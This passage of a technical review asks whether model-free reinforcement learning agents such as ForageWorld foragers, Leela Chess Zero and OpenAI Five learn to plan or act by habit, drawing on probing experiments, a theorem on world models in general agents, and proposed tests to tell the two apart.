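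The agent uses PPO with a recurrent memory of 512 numbers and a discount horizon of 100 steps, and it trained for 3 billion steps. In a new arena, it first walks in widening loops around its starting point, then returns to food patches by direct routes. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 choices of which patch to revisit, pooled from five agents. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and avoided patches where they had met predators. A rule that weighs these three factors could produce the same choices without simulating the trip.

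The evidence for planning comes from the agent's memory:

1. Record the memory and the agent's position at every step.
2. Fit a linear decoder that predicts where the agent was, or will be, a fixed number of steps away. Use a separate decoder for each distance in time.
3. Train on the first 75% of each episode and test on the last 25%.
4. Compare the errors with a baseline based on how far the agent moves on average in that time.

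The decoders beat the baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future, and worked across different arenas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as a capacity for long-horizon planning.

The baseline is too weak to support that claim because it doesn't use the agent's current position, which limits where the agent can go next. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena, for example, can only move west or along the edge. A decoder that knew only the agent's current position and direction might therefore also beat the baseline. The researchers had used an additional training objective to train the network to report the agent's position.

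When they removed that objective, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance. The agent still moved in much the same way, although it performed worse in large arenas. If the decoded information were a plan that guided the agent's movements, losing it should have changed them more. The agent may then have stored a plan in a form the linear decoders couldn't read, but the experiment gives no evidence of one. The paper also doesn't show the agent comparing two possible routes, or changing its route after an intervention on its memory.

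### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence of look-ahead outside Sokoban comes from chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a single pass through Leela Chess Zero's policy network, with search switched off. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so they could look for signs of a future move in the numbers for the squares it would involve.

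In positions where one line of play was clearly best, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. More importantly, changing the network's activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its current move. Parts of the network also moved information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, as one would expect if the later moves helped to decide the first. In 2025, Diogo Cruz extended this work and found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looked ahead depended strongly on the position.

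This is much stronger evidence than the decoders give for OpenAI Five or ForageWorld, because the interventions show that information about future moves affects which move the network chooses. But Leela, like MuZero, learns from the results of its own searches, which a model-free agent doesn't have. The result shows that a network can learn to look ahead, but not that it would learn to do so from model-free training on a long task. The look-ahead also covers only a few moves in a game of about 80.

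### What a general agent must know

If experiments can't settle the question for long tasks, mathematics might. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that reliably achieves many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. Their theorem rests on these premises:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, and the agent sees the full state.
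- The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one.
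- The agent's choices are not random.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only watch the agent's choices for different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

The proof turns the agent's choices into a measurement. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and nobody but the agent has ever pressed it. The method works as follows:

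1. Offer the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can first step left and then press the lever 100 times so that the door opens at most k times, or first step right and then press it 100 times so that the door opens more than k times.
2. Record whether it steps left or right.
3. Repeat for every k from 0 to 100. A perfect agent steps right while k is below 30 and left from 30 onwards.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by 100, which gives 0.30.

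These goals have a depth of 201, and the bound on the error is about 0.05 for a perfect agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds a tenth as often. The bound shrinks as goals get deeper, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The bound is less informative for rare events, where even a small error can be larger than the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need such a model if its goals concern only the next step. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

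*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's premises. The theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the state, and if it chooses at random among actions, as long as δ is below 0.5. It also requires the agent to handle only goals with two alternatives, far fewer than all goals of the same depth.

### Why a model is not yet planning

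The theorem concerns what someone could work out from the agent's choices and doesn't restrict how the agent makes them. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy all the premises, so it must contain a model of the environment, but an agent using it only has to look up one entry to choose an action. Pong and colleagues' temporal difference models are a practical example. Their Q-function contains a one-step model, but the agent can act by picking the action with the highest value.

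No neural network could store that table for a large environment, so a general agent would need a more compact way to choose actions. It could plan with a model, but it could also use other methods, such as learning a separate skill for each kind of subgoal and a rule for choosing among them. The theorem is compatible with all of these methods.

The theorem also doesn't cover most of the agents described here. OpenAI Five, the Pokémon agent and the ForageWorld agent each maximise one fixed reward and take no goals as input, so nobody could run the lever experiment on them. Their environments don't meet the first premise either. A destroyed tower in Dota 2 stays destroyed, and a dead forager can't return to any earlier state. Even Sokoban doesn't meet it, since the agent can't pull a box out of a corner.

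Depth is also different from episode length, since "eventually reach the far side of the map" is a single subgoal whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Success on a long task with one simple goal therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned a model, though success on a short task with many ordered subgoals can. The theorem supports a version of the claim that long tasks favour learning a model, but only for agents that can carry out many different long sequences of instructions.

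### Thinking as an action

An agent might also learn to deliberate if thinking is one of the actions it can choose. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study actions that earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world, but lead the agent to act better afterwards. The main example is language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper adds "thought states" to the usual Markov decision process, so that at each step the agent either acts in the world or changes its thought state.

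A perfect agent would never think in this model, because each thought delays the reward by a step and a perfect policy already takes the best action in every thought state. Thinking helps only when the policy is imperfect and takes better actions in one thought state than in another. Hanna and Corrado prove that an exact version of model-free learning switches from acting to thinking only if the new thought state has a higher value than the current one.

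Their example is a corridor of ten states with a reward at the right end. The starting policy walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of learning, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks right. After ten rounds, it walks right in both thought states without thinking first.

Whether thinking emerges depends on what the starting policy can already do. Suppose random play reaches the goal once in 1,000 tries in one thought state and once in 10 in another. If the agent finds the thought that switches it from the first state to the second in more than 1% of its tries, that thought makes the goal easier to discover and lowers a bound on the effective horizon.

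In a test on a small grid, researchers first trained a network to imitate an agent that produced a symbol for one of two corners and then walked to that corner. They then rewarded the network only for visiting both corners in order. The network that could produce the symbols learned much faster than the one that couldn't, and it learned to produce each symbol before walking to its corner. Networks that started from random weights learned nothing, with or without the symbols.

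They also tested eleven language models on adding five four-digit numbers. The models got 0 to 7% right when they had to answer immediately, and 28 to 96% when the prompt included the partial sums. This shows that a better thought state raises the chance of success, as their theory requires. But the prompt left the models only one addition to do, so the test doesn't show that they would find these thoughts themselves.

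In Hanna and Corrado's model, a thought is itself an action and needn't predict anything, unlike the plans that DRC forms inside its network in Sokoban. Their model also assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. That suits mathematics problems and board games, but not Dota 2, where the enemy keeps moving.

### Habits and good values

A simpler explanation for how all these agents handle long tasks is that an agent with good value estimates and a good policy can react to what it sees and remembers. It looks ahead only in the sense that training has already built the consequences of its actions into its policy.

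This explanation also accounts for the decoders. If an agent's policy is fixed and its world is fairly regular, a good description of the present is enough to predict much of the future, just as a passenger who knows a car's position and direction can guess where a driver who turns by habit will be in ten minutes. Training makes behaviour more regular and memories more accurate, so predictions should improve even if the agent never plans.

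The main difficulty for this explanation is that the agents succeed in situations they haven't seen before. No two games of Dota 2 are the same, and ForageWorld builds a new arena for every episode, so the agents can't have memorised what to do. But a simple rule can also work in new situations. "Go back to the last place with many cows and no predators" works in any arena, and it fits the choices that Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured. DeepNash in Stratego and Agent57 in Atari also succeeded on long tasks without search, and their scores fit either explanation.

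### Telling them apart

Several observations would favour one explanation over the other.

| Test | An agent that plans | An agent with habits and good values |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the game still and run the network for longer | Chooses better, especially when the outcome depends on distant events | Changes little |
| Predict its future from its memory, and from the full history of the game with an equally powerful decoder | Memory is clearly better | Both are about equally good |
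| Look for futures it doesn't choose | Several appear, and the bad ones fade before it acts | Only the future it will follow appears |
| Overwrite the decoded future | Carries out the new plan over many steps | Ignores the change or behaves erratically |
| Change a distant consequence in a way it can see but has never met in training | Changes its first move at once | Changes its first move only after more training |

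None of these tests is decisive alone. Extra time might help a network recognise a complicated situation without any search, for example, and an agent that does plan might fail the last test because its model is wrong. Together, they come close to the three-part test that Bush and colleagues applied to DRC. DRC passed versions of the first four tests above and did less well on the last.

There is some evidence that Leela's policy network passes the third and fourth tests. Researchers have tried only weak versions of the second test on OpenAI Five and the ForageWorld agents. The first test would be easy to try in ForageWorld by pausing the arena for a few steps while the network keeps updating its memory. In Dota 2, one could write a different tower into the decoded memory and see whether all five characters go there.

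To connect these results to task length, researchers would have to run the same tests on agents trained on short and long versions of one task. The ForageWorld experiments come closest. Removing the objective that trained the agent to predict its own position hurt its performance in large arenas but not in small ones. Knowing its position is a small part of a world model, and it evidently became more useful as distances grew. But without that objective, decoding showed no sign that the agent had learned its position, even after billions of steps in the large arena, so ordinary model-free training apparently did not produce this knowledge.

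If that pattern is common, longer tasks would increase the benefit of learned search without making model-free training much more likely to produce it. Shaped rewards would further weaken the pressure to learn search, because they let an agent such as the Pokémon player succeed with a horizon of a few hundred steps. Learned search seems more likely where an agent faces hard choices early, can see enough to predict what follows, and gets no rewards along the way. Few of the long tasks that model-free agents have solved meet all these conditions.
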